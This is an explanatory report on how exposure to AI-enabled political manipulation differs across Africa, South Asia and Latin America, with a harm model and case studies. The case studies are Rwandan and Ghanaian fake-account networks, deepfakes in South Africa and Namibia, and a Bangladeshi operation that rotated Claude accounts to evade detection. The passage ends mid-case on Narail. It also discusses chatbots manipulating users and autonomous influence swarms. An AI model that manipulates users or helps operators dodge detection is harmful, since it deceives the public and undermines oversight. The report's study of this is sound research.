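# Uneven global exposure to AI manipulation and what it means for safety priorities

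## What does it mean to say that exposure to AI manipulation is uneven?

AI manipulation is the use of AI to change what people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Examples include a faked recording of a politician, a scam video that uses a celebrity's face, many fake accounts praising the same general, and a chatbot that plays on a user's fears to steer a decision. It happens in rich and poor countries, but many researchers and campaigners hold that it does the most harm in the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often called the "Global South".

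Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that limited regulatory capacity and fragile media "may heighten vulnerability" in Africa's conflict-affected states and hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian rule. Capacity4dev's *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* states more firmly that fragile governance, low media literacy and limited oversight make communities in parts of Africa particularly susceptible. Most versions of the claim that exposure is uneven rest on three proposed causes.

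Exposure is uneven partly because some countries have weak news media. Where newsrooms lack money or independence, fewer journalists check a false story, and fewer people believe the journalists who do. *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (Ncube, Wasserman and Seward, 2026) describes a Brazilian market in which 26 conglomerates dominate and only 39% of people say they trust the media. The pressure is more direct in Mali, where about 68% of journalists and media professionals in a survey cited by Schroeder and colleagues reported concerns about censorship or said they censored themselves.

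Weak moderation in local languages also contributes to uneven exposure. Moderation means finding, labelling, limiting or removing content that breaks a platform's rules. According to Ncube and colleagues, foreign platforms dominate advertising markets across Africa but invest little in moderation or language support there, and automated systems miss local idiom. A disinformation researcher in Ethiopia told Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, that the efforts of Meta and X in Ethiopian languages "have not been effective".

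The remaining cause is distribution through private messaging apps. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. The company therefore cannot scan the text for falsehoods, and fact-checkers see a rumour only if somebody passes it on. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups and identified AI-made deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as one of the ways false narratives spread. The study shows that such material circulates in private groups, but not whether it travels further there than on public platforms.

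### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, provides definitions intended for measurement. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion openly uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, by contrast, forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging changes how a choice is presented.

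Suppose a voter is deciding between two candidates. A leaflet with accurate figures on school spending is rational persuasion. A series of true but carefully chosen crime reports, sent late at night to frighten her into a decision, is manipulation. A cloned voice announcing that her candidate has withdrawn is deception. A threat to stop her food ration is coercion, and printing one name at the top of the ballot is a nudge. Real cases are harder to classify because most political speech appeals to emotion somewhere.

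Because the definition depends on method, content is not manipulative just because it uses AI. Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison during the 2024 election, and his party used an AI version of his voice to deliver its message. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Artificial Intelligence and the Escalation of Political Manipulation in South Asia* (2025) lists this among the technology's positive uses. False content is not always manipulative either. A man who forwards a fake clip to his cousins in good faith spreads misinformation, while the person who made the clip to mislead people produced disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose.

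Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. An attempt to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. Outcome harm arises only when the attempt succeeds and the resulting change damages the target's own interests. The European Union's AI Act likewise bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Claims about uneven exposure mostly concern outcomes, but the DeepMind definition of outcome harm is too narrow for them because it covers only the target. A false rumour that starts a riot can injure people who never saw it.

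### AI as a tool and AI as the other party

People can use AI to make or spread manipulative content, which reaches its audience through ordinary channels such as Facebook, WhatsApp or the radio. An AI system can also converse with the target directly, generating each reply in response to what the target has just written.

As a tool, AI mainly changes costs. According to *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), it makes it cheaper to produce plausible content, translate and localise it, simulate personas and flood the information space. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate observes that campaigns in South Asia that once needed central coordination can now start at regional or local level. Cheaper production means more attempts, but not necessarily more convincing ones. Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign whose output of articles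 rose when it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

Researchers have different kinds of evidence about the two roles. Fact-checks, platform reports and collections of messages record what circulated but seldom how it affected people. Conversation experiments measure an effect by asking participants to state a belief before and after talking with a model, but they don't measure how often such conversations happen outside the laboratory. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran such experiments in Britain, the United States and India, state that they did not assess models as tools for generating content for influence campaigns, so their results cannot settle questions about deepfakes on WhatsApp.

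The three proposed causes explain uneven exposure to AI as a tool much better than uneven exposure to AI as a conversation partner. No newsroom or platform moderator reviews a private exchange with a chatbot, whether the user is in Norway or Niger. The user's protection depends largely on safeguards in and around the model, such as trained refusals and filters, and on how well they work in the user's language.

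The roles could merge in a malicious AI swarm, which Schroeder and colleagues define as a coordinated system of AI agents that keep lasting identities, adapt to feedback and pursue a shared influence objective. These agents could argue back when a reader objects. The researchers report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation.

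### Breaking harm into factors

"Exposure" covers how many people meet manipulative content, how often, and with how little chance of correction. To get from exposure to harm takes two more quantities, the effect on each person and the cost of that effect. A rough estimate multiplies five factors:

- attempts: the number of campaigns in a year;
- reach: the number of people who meet each campaign;
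- effect: the share of those people whose belief changes;
- persistence: the share of changed beliefs that no correction reverses in time;
- consequence: the average harm from each belief that persists.

A high value for one factor can produce little harm if another is near zero, and British evidence suggests this is common. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 fact-checks of confirmed or suspected AI content that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. For each, they asked whether the claim was substantively false, whether enough people believed it to cause a particular consequence, and whether believers had the capacity and motivation to act. They judged 94 of the 112 substantively false or misleading, yet 66 had little or no potential for specific harm. In 24 cases too few people believed the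 claim, in 19 the topic was trivial, in 17 the inaccuracy was narrow, and in the few others believers could not or did not want to act.

These are judgements about potential harm, and Full Fact selects claims it considers worth checking, so the proportions do not describe all AI fakes in Britain. Even so, counting every item as harmful would have given a total more than double the researchers' figure of 46.

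Consequences are the hardest factor to put on one scale. Losses from a scam grow roughly in proportion to the number of victims. Lost votes change who governs only when the margin is small. Violence can take only a few dozen believers on one street. It also happens in rich countries, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues list the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings among British events in which false information played a part. Still, poverty and disease can make a false belief more harmful. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) cites the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, when people refused treatment and attacked health workers. Those outbreaks came before today's generative tools, so they are evidence of the harm a changed belief can do, not of AI's role in changing it.

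### Two invented countries

All the numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each have 10 million adults. A typical campaign reaches 40% of adults in A, where internet use is high, and 20% in B. In both countries, 5% of the people reached come to believe the campaign's false claim. Journalists and platforms correct 60% of those beliefs in A before anyone acts on them, but only 10% in B.

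One campaign in country A reaches 4 million people, changes 200,000 beliefs and leaves 80,000 of them uncorrected. One campaign in country B reaches 2 million people, changes 100,000 beliefs and leaves 90,000 uncorrected. If each country has ten campaigns a year and each lasting false belief counts as one unit of harm, B suffers slightly more harm than A (900,000 units a year compared with 800,000), but small changes in these figures would reverse the order.

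| Assumptions | Harm in A | Harm in B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, ten campaigns each | 800,000 | 900,000 | B |
| Starting values, but A corrects only 50% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | A |
| Starting values, but A attracts 15 campaigns | 1,200,000 | 900,000 | A |
| 15 campaigns in A, and radio and word of mouth lift B's reach to 30% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 | B |
| 15 campaigns in A, and each lasting false belief does twice the harm in B | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 | B |

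If B has half of A's reach and everything else is equal, B suffers more harm only if the share of false beliefs left uncorrected there is more than twice A's share. Weak institutions make this more likely but don't guarantee it. Either way, a person whom a campaign reaches is more likely to end up with a lasting false belief in B than in A (4.5% against 2% on the starting values). So "people in B are more at risk" and "A suffers more harm" can both be true.

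A twofold gap in reach is realistic. Schroeder and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. They accept that partial connectivity limits the threat, but add that the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whose posts feed radio talk shows and conversation. A falsehood can therefore reach people who are offline even if the online correction doesn't, an effect modeled in the table's fourth row.

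The factors are also not independent, although multiplying them treats them as if they were. Poor AI performance in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on, weakens automated moderation and detection, but it also weakens the attacker's model. Schroeder and colleagues call this a double asymmetry and warn against treating such languages simply as a protective barrier, since attackers can switch to a dominant regional language or hire local writers. The same shortage of text can therefore reduce attempts and increase persistence.

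### More attempts, more harm, or less sight of it

"Uneven" can refer to the number of attempts, to the harm that each attempt does, or to how much of the harm anyone can see. Evidence that exposure is uneven in one of these senses is not evidence that it is uneven in the others. Suppose that one place, A, faces 15 campaigns and investigators detect 12, while another, B, faces 10 and investigators detect 2. The published record would show six times as many campaigns in A as in B, although A actually faces only 1.5 times as many.

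Real records have gaps of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues cite a systematic review that found English-language research on AI and disinformation concentrated on events in the United States, with little attention to Africa. Proving that AI played any part is hard even where fact-checkers have funds and expert contacts. In the British sample, Full Fact's verdict was unequivocal in only 33 of 112 cases. Poor visibility is a reason to distrust low counts from B, but not to assume that the missing number is large. It also adds to the harm, because a rumour goes uncorrected when nobody outside the group has seen it.

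### Why Africa, South Asia and Latin America are separate cases

The proposed causes do not always occur together. Most Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, for which digital text is plentiful, so thin moderation in local languages should matter less there than in Ethiopia, except for speakers of Indigenous languages. Ncube and colleagues describe a different problem in the region, where a few powerful families and companies own the media and audiences have moved online, with 65% of media consumers relying on social media for news. Radio was still the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that the survey network Afrobarometer covered in 2024–2025. In India, the state has considerable power over messaging apps. Its rules require encrypted services to reveal where viral content began, which weakens privacy somewhat.

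Public attitudes toward AI also don't divide neatly between richer and poorer countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey on the subject. Among the low- and middle-income countries covered, Brazilians and Argentines worried most about AI, roughly as much as Americans and Europeans, while Nigerians and Indians worried least. Concern may affect how readily people doubt what they see, though it is not a measure of exposure.

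Exposure varies too much within a continent to treat it as a single unit. Schroeder and colleagues compared Mali and Ethiopia because both have armed conflict, restricted media and low or uneven trust in institutions. In Mali, rival domestic and foreign actors compete in a fragmented information space with weak gatekeepers. In Ethiopia, the government organises a "media army", pays activists and influencers, and uses the language of fact-checking in its own messages. Giving the state more power over platforms might improve the correction of false claims in a country like Mali, but in Ethiopia it would strengthen one of the main sources of attempts at manipulation.

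## What has AI manipulation looked like in African countries?

Most of the AI manipulation documented in African countries is either bulk text from fake accounts or crude fake video and audio of famous people. Much of it has favoured the party in power. In several cases hardly anyone outside the operation seems to have engaged with it, and nobody has shown that it changed an election result. Forecasts for the continent go much further than the documented cases.

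### Fake accounts in Rwanda and Ghana

In May 2024 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories and its partners published "Rwanda Classified", a set of reports on the Rwandan government's treatment of its critics, including the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali. Hostile posts soon filled the project's hashtag on X. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a study by researchers at Clemson University in the United States, traced many of them to a single network. Wack, writing for allAfrica (2024), reported that the network had at least 464 accounts and had posted over 650,000 messages since January. Some messages praised President Paul Kagame's government or attacked the reporters. Others filled the discussion with unrelated material, such as posts about sports clubs.

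Investigators usually catch such networks because many accounts paste identical text. ChatGPT let the Rwandan operators make one point in hundreds of slightly different ways, but some posts still contained the instructions to ChatGPT or the start of its answer. One post quoted by Africa Confidential began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", Kagame's party.

The Clemson findings led OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to ban a set of accounts in Rwanda. According to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), some of the X accounts posted hundreds of times an hour in English, French and Kinyarwanda, but no post the company found had more than nine replies, likes or shares. The network's hashtags were sometimes among the top ten trends in Rwanda, though other people were using them too.

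Likes are a poor measure of a campaign meant to bury information. Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, reports that the 464 accounts produced 44% of all posts with the project's hashtag in the days after publication. Wack told her that the apparent aim was to discredit the investigation and make the relevant information harder to find. The 44% figure doesn't show how many people saw the posts, and nobody measured how many readers gave up looking. In February 2025, after the bans, Hervada found the network active again, now mostly posting about the war in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. One account published 40 posts in 11 minutes, and another shared mocking pictures of South Africa's president that came from Grok, the AI built into X.

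Two separate influence operations supported the governing party's candidate, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, before Ghana's presidential election of December 2024. Dimitriadis (2024), in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, exposed 171 fake accounts on X for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) reports that the accounts posted at regular intervals, often ten or more times a day, and got most of their likes and reposts from one another. A detection tool rated it "highly likely" that ChatGPT had written the posts. Such tools make mistakes, but the regular timing of the posts supports that rating.

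By the time Rest of World published its article, X had suspended two of the 171 accounts and restricted two more. Dimitriadis told the magazine that the network had added nothing new to Ghana's political debate. It repeated already popular slogans, including the accusation that the opposition candidate, John Mahama, was a drunkard, which he denies. Thousands of other accounts used the same hashtags, so Dimitriadis could not isolate the network's effect.

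OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes the other operation, a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana" with a website and accounts on six platforms. OpenAI linked it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, but did not connect it with the 171 accounts. Its popularity on Instagram looked artificial. More than half of its roughly 900,000 followers there also followed one particular account about Australian legislation. Many posts had some 30 comments, but the operators used ChatGPT to write comments in batches of 30, which left perhaps two real comments on a typical post, or none. Its follower count on X, 1,535, looked more natural. OpenAI rated the operation's impact 2 on a six-point scale, meaning that it was active on several platforms but there was no evidence that real people spread its content.

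Bawumia lost the election. Fact-Check Ghana's *Inside the Hashtag Cold Wars* also describes coordinated hashtag campaigns that people ran without bots, so AI-written posts were one part of a larger effort to make support look wider than it was.

### Fake voices and faces in South Africa and Namibia

The best-known fakes in South Africa's 2024 election campaign impersonated famous Americans. *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a fake Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress (ANC) won and a fake Eminem insulting the party. A fake Donald Trump told South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe, the party of former president Jacob Zuma. Zuma's daughter shared the Trump clip on X, where it drew more than 150,000 views.

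She added laughing emojis, and other users replied with fake Trump endorsements of rival parties. If most viewers took the clip as a joke, its 150,000 views are little evidence of deception. A picture of a road full of potholes below Cape Town's Table Mountain was more deceptive. Its maker had labelled it as AI art, but a Facebook user later posted it as a real photograph of the city.

DFRLab found few AI fakes compared with older kinds of disinformation, and no evidence that they affected the election result. One of the campaign's most persistent falsehoods, that officials count unused votes as votes for the ANC, has circulated since at least 2011. It spreads without AI because people already distrust elections. However, DFRLab worked mainly from public posts, and Gondwe's collection of WhatsApp messages shows that deepfakes also circulated in private groups.

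AI-generated content went viral in Namibia from early 2024, ahead of the November election, according to *Countering #Elections2024 Mis- & Disinformation* (2025) by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a Namibian think tank. WhatsApp appeared to be the preferred channel for false election content of all kinds. One AI video was part of a smear campaign that accused the opposition candidate Panduleni Itula of being a British agent. Another clip, reproduced in IPPR's *Bulletin 5* (2025), used a fake Biden voice to back the ruling party, Swapo. IPPR traced the most visible campaigns to allies of both Swapo and Itula's party.

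The most prominent fake appeared to show Swapo's candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, collapsing at a rally. IPPR's *Bulletin 2* (2025) describes it as part of a campaign to present her as too old and ill to govern. Van Damme (2025), in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, calls the attacks gendered because they used her age and sex to question her fitness for office, though they were not sexualised. Van Damme judges that most of the Namibian fakes had limited impact, and Nandi-Ndaitwah won with 58% of the vote.

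The two organisations' terms could mislead anyone counting cases. Van Damme writes that Namibia had no verified deepfakes and classes the Biden and collapse clips as "cheapfakes", a word that normally means misleading media made without AI. IPPR also calls the clips "cheap-fake", but it means that they were crude and easy to recognise, and it says they were generated by AI. A database would therefore record no AI fakes in Namibia if it followed Van Damme's wording, but several if it followed IPPR's.

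The Namibian case offers better evidence for weak news media as a cause of uneven exposure than for weak moderation in local languages. CIVICUS says the fakes exposed weak moderation in those languages, but its Namibian case study gives no data on moderation in any of them. IPPR found that newsrooms did little fact-checking of their own and mostly reported speeches and events, which gave smears a respectable outlet. Namibia's press is among the freest in Africa, and Van Damme cites a survey in which 75% of Namibians said journalists could report without government interference. Despite this freedom, newsrooms evidently lacked the staff to check claims and the habit of doing so.

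The fakes have continued since the election, apparently to make money. In October 2025, a widely shared deepfake showed Nandi-Ndaitwah, by then president, promoting an investment scheme, according to TRT Afrika's *Namibia flags deepfake video of president promoting investment scheme* (2025).

### Nigeria before its 2027 election

Nigeria holds a general election early in 2027, and much of the discussion about AI there is about what might happen. allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article from late November, also describes what has already happened. An editor at the fact-checking organisation DUBAWA says parties are inflating crowds to exaggerate their support. The preliminary voter register reportedly contains faces that look AI-generated, and the electoral commission is investigating. A lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks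 at a rally later claimed the clips were manipulated.

Only the crowd pictures fit the definition of AI manipulation. Fake faces in a register may point to fraudulent registrations, but they don't work by persuading voters. The lawmaker's excuse needed no AI content. It is an example of what legal scholars call the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Akintunde Babatunde, who directs a Nigerian journalism centre, thinks doubt about real evidence is a deeper danger than belief in fakes. DUBAWA's editor describes AI disinformation as "becoming commonplace" but gives no count, so the article doesn't establish whether there is more of it than before the 2023 election, when deepfakes falsely tied candidates to terrorism.

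The commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, has warned that AI could damage the credibility of the vote and has announced a unit to detect deepfakes. In mid-October the civil society group Yiaga Africa held a three-day forum in Abuja with the commission, technology companies and journalists. In the outcome document, which allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) summarises from the newspaper Premium Times, participants warned of cloned voices and AI-generated election announcements. They asked platforms to label AI-made political content, strengthen moderation in Nigerian languages and respond quickly to impersonation. They also asked political parties to adopt a code of conduct on AI, and newsrooms to set up forensics desks.

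Many of the demands were about the commission's own use of AI. allAfrica (2026), republishing a report from the newspaper Daily Trust, lists calls for a published AI framework, independent audits before the vote and a clear procedure for handling results. If software flags a voter as a duplicate, a person should investigate before anyone deletes the entry. A wrongful deletion could keep someone from voting even if nobody was trying to manipulate the election.

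Amupitan said algorithms "will not, and must never, decide the 2027 vote". Microsoft made the most specific corporate promise, saying it would load the final list of candidates into its systems to restrict misleading images of them. That may stop some casual forgers, but others can use another company's tool or an open model.

### Governments and their supporters

Fears about AI and African elections often focus on foreign powers or anonymous troublemakers, and foreign operations do exist. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports on a network that targeted Mali, Nigeria, Togo and Uganda, among other countries, and used AI-generated profile photos and advertisements to look local. Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* lists 50 accounts that post about Sudan's war, blaming the Sudanese army and praising the United Arab Emirates. Jones identifies them as AI-written partly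 from odd idioms and repeated slogans, which is weaker evidence than the prompts left in the Rwandan posts.

A large share of the documented cases nevertheless benefits governments already in power. In Kenya, DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes accounts that appeared to coordinate to boost hashtags supporting the government's finance bill and opposing the people who protested it. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* examines videos in which AI versions of singers such as R. Kelly and Eminem praise Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. In Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues report AI-made images, video, voices and music supporting the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. This material appeared on X and TikTok, and former officials and pro-government accounts helped spread some of it.

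A government or politician can benefit from a campaign without running it. OpenAI tied the Rwandan accounts to "individuals in Rwanda", not to the government. In Ghana, it named a company but no client. A fan could make a song about Traoré as easily as an official could. Ethiopia's government has the clearest organisational role because of its "media army", though the media army does not depend on AI.

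Governments can also punish a platform that interferes. Schroeder and colleagues recount that Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception before Uganda's 2021 election, and that the country then lost access to Facebook. Better moderation by a foreign company can therefore lead to ordinary users losing the service, a risk seldom discussed in proposals that treat African governments only as victims or regulators.

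### From AI-assisted writing to autonomous agents

Schroeder and colleagues group AI influence operations into four levels by how much the AI does without human direction. They don't assign particular campaigns to these levels. The examples below are based on what investigators have published about each campaign.

| Level | What happens | Documented African examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | People use AI to create, translate or vary messages | Fake clips in South Africa and Namibia; Red Sea material in Ethiopia |
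| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts keep separate identities and post matching content, mostly under human direction | The Rwandan network; the 171 accounts in Ghana |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigns | AI agents respond to reactions, change messages or targets and coordinate with less supervision | None known |
| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves | None known |

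Even level 2 is a slightly generous rating for the Rwandan and Ghanaian networks. Their accounts had names and stolen or invented faces, but little else to tell them apart. The Ghanaian accounts posted on a schedule, and numbers at the start of some Rwandan posts suggest that somebody was working through a list. Almost nobody replied, and neither network seems to have adapted to that.

Schroeder and colleagues call level 4 speculative, and their account of Mali is a forecast. They chose Mali because its armed conflict, foreign interference and active online public mean AI agents could do especially serious damage there. Rival campaigns already exist in the country, but the researchers report none run by AI. Their Ethiopian case includes documented AI propaganda, and they forecast that AI could take over some of the work that officials, activists and influencers now do by hand.

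The empty rows in the table are weaker evidence of absence than they look, because investigators found the existing networks through repeated wording, fixed timing and careless mistakes, which a level 3 system would show less often. But the human networks in Ethiopia and Ghana show that a government or party can organise thousands of posts without autonomous agents, so governments and parties may have little need for them yet.

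### Does low internet use protect people?

The simplest objection to the idea that Africans are unusually exposed to AI manipulation is that Africa has low internet use and relies on radio for news. A campaign that reaches one in ten internet users would reach 7.4% of the population at the worldwide rate of internet use (74%), but only 3.6% at the rate estimated for Africa (36%). To make up the difference, each person reached in Africa would have to pass the message to about one more person offline, even if nobody in the better-connected population passed it on. The gap is larger for richer countries, where internet use is above the world average.

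Countries vary widely around the regional figure. Van Damme reports that 62% of people in Namibia use the internet and about 23% use social media. Many campaigns also use a platform with a narrow audience. IPPR notes that Swapo, Namibia's largest party, had fewer than 4,000 followers on X before the election it won. The Rwandan and Ghanaian networks on X could not have reached most voters directly even if their posts had been popular.

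Schroeder and colleagues reply that direct reach is the wrong measure. They draw on the "two-step flow", a 1955 theory that media influence the public mainly through well-informed people who pass messages on. The connected minority does this when radio programmes and conversations pick up its posts. Someone who hears a rumour on the radio cannot see that it began with a new account with a stolen profile picture. Journalists and election monitors may also mistake posts from many fake accounts for national opinion. But relying on intermediaries can also protect people if a presenter or village leader refuses to repeat a rumour.

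This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. OpenAI looked for mainstream media coverage of Empowering Ghana's content and found none. In Namibia, IPPR saw news outlets lend credibility to smears, though mostly smears that needed no AI. The clearest success was a Russia-aligned campaign that used ChatGPT to write articles under the name of an invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin". According to Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed*, one of South Africa's largest media groups published the articles as serious analysis, and other African outlets then picked them up. Readers of those outlets could therefore encounter the campaign's propaganda without following a suspicious account.

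## What has AI manipulation looked like in South Asia?

Political AI content in South Asia reaches many more people than the fake networks in Rwanda and Ghana did. Single clips in Bangladesh have drawn over a million views, and India's main parties post AI videos from their official accounts. Yet most falsehoods that fact-checkers record in the two countries still rely on old footage, edited speeches and forged news graphics. Nobody has shown that AI changed who won an election in the region. AI has more clearly affected how much false content there is and what form it takes, such as a written rumour or a video of a person speaking to the camera.

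### A one-person fake newsroom in Bangladesh

A mass uprising in 2024 drove Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, from office, and her party, the Awami League, has been banned since May 2025. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes an operation that produced fake Bengali news favouring the party. One person ran the operation from Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh.

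The operator used a program to request text from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 picture descriptions. The picture descriptions were probably for another AI tool to turn into images. The operator then converted the text into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator aimed to feed continuous livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator called the output "fake news" and wanted it kept simple "so even village people understand".

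Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or 100 batches. The operation ran for about 16 months, according to *আওয়ামী লীগের পক্ষে ভুয়া খবর ছড়ানোর নেটওয়ার্ক শনাক্ত, ২৯ অ্যাকাউন্ট বন্ধ* (2026), a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin. If the count is nearly complete, the operation produced some 19 stories a month, which one hired writer could have matched. AI therefore mainly saved labour and turned text into something that people who read little could watch. The 29 accounts that press reports describe as closed were Claude accounts, not fake Facebook profiles, and the operator rotated them to avoid usage limits and detection.

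Anthropic found the operation through internal investigations. An AI company can see such material being produced but can see little of what happens after publication. Its investigators saw matching videos on several Bangladesh-focused channels on all three platforms, but they couldn't identify every channel involved and found no evidence of a wider audience. They rated the operation 3 on a six-point scale, compared with the 2 that OpenAI gave Empowering Ghana on the same scale. The same report gives a 4 to a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, whose content a local FM station broadcast daily.

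This operation supported the Awami League, which had lost power, whereas much of the AI manipulation documented in Africa favoured governments. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the operation.

### Bangladesh's 2026 election

Videos of invented voters were the most visible use of AI before Bangladesh's election of 12 February 2026. Toma, of the Bangladeshi research and fact-checking outlet Dismislab, reviewed 70 campaign videos that appeared on Facebook over 11 days in June 2025. Google's video generator Veo produced most of them. The videos showed invented rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers and clerics saying which party they supported. Supporters of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami started the trend, and other parties' supporters copied it. According to The Daily Star, the 70 videos drew over 23 million views, an average of about 328,000 each.

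Viewers who mistake an AI-generated voter for a real one receive false evidence of a party's support. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI* describes a clip from January in which a figure presented as Hindu says that "we Hindus" will vote for the scales, Jamaat's symbol. The clip passed 1.6 million views. Another video, which passed one million views, shows a man in army uniform backing a party. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* reports that this video was still online four days after the Bangladesh Army had warned the public about such fakes. The army issued a similar warning on 1 December 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026).

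These view counts don't show how many viewers were fooled or how many already supported the party.

AI plays a smaller role in fact-checkers' records. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* combines the work of nine fact-checking organisations from 11 December 2025 to 20 February 2026. They debunked 1,185 political falsehoods, of which 528 were directly about the election. About 12% of those 528 were generated or altered with AI, and nearly seven in ten of the AI items were videos. A second breakdown, in a Dhaka Tribune opinion article, puts the AI share at 16%, below out-of-context material (24%) and forged news cards (21%).

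These cards, known in Bangladesh as photocards, imitate the graphics that newspapers and television channels post online, and often carry an invented quotation. Graphic cards in this style made up 54.5% of the cases in Raso's analysis. They work because people trust some established news brands.

Other counts of AI content around the election differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports 72 fact-checked cases. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) cites a Daily Star count of nearly 97 items on Facebook. Islam, also of Dismislab, documented over 800 AI videos in the first half of January. The Election Commission said it had used United Nations Development Programme software to find 86,000 pieces of AI-made misinformation, according to DigiBangla Tech's *EC Detects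 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls*.

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Global Voices | Fact-checked cases of AI-manipulated election content | 72 |
| The Daily Star | AI items on Facebook before the vote | About 97 |
| Raso | AI items among 1,185 debunked political falsehoods | 150 |
| Islam | AI videos on three platforms, 1–15 January, with some repeats | Over 800 |
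| Election Commission | Items identified with monitoring software | 86,000 |

Fact-checkers count a claim once however many people post it, and they can check only a small part of what circulates. Monitoring software may count every copy and can misclassify ordinary videos as AI-generated, so the commission's total doesn't show how many separate fakes existed. Even the lowest count, the 72 Global Voices cases, depends on what counts as AI manipulation, since 20 of them involved false quotations on AI-edited photocards, which people can also forge with ordinary image software.

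Global Voices concludes that "AI overhauled the political battlefield", but its figures give little evidence that AI affected the election result. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) was the target in 47 of the 72 cases and still won. It took 209 of 300 seats, according to Das in *From election to Iran war*. The BNP might have won by more without the fakes, but nobody has compared voters who saw them with similar voters who did not.

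If AI changed any result, it was most likely through a late fake in a close local race. On election day, AI videos showed two independent candidates, in Narayanganj-2 and Khagrachhari, withdrawing and asking people to vote for a rival. Corrections had only hours to reach voters. Dismislab found that the winning margin was under 5,000 votes in 22 constituencies. A convincing clip could matter in a race that close, although there is no evidence that either of these videos did. Most last-minute falsehoods did not use AI. In the 48 hours before voting, when campaigning is illegal, fact-checkers recorded 95 election falsehoods but only 11 political items made with AI. Raso suggests that short claims about cancelled polls or withdrawn candidates were quicker to produce than synthetic video.

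AI-generated content often served a purpose that old footage could serve as well. Das found that 97% of the falsehoods about the Awami League between January and March favoured the party, and that rallies were their most common subject. Some posts showed AI-generated crowds, while others reused footage of earlier demonstrations. Both gave the impression that the banned party could still draw large crowds.

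### How a false story from Narail reached India

On 18 November 2026, attackers killed two local BNP leaders in Narail, a district in south-western Bangladesh. Two days later, in apparent retaliation, a crowd looted and burned houses in the village of Bendarchar. Reporters who visited found 60 to 70 damaged houses, most linked to the Awami League, and reported that no Hindus lived in the village. They identified one attack on a Hindu-owned house in the area, and its owner was a local Awami League official. Posts online described the event as the burning of 200 houses and a wave of violence against Hindus.

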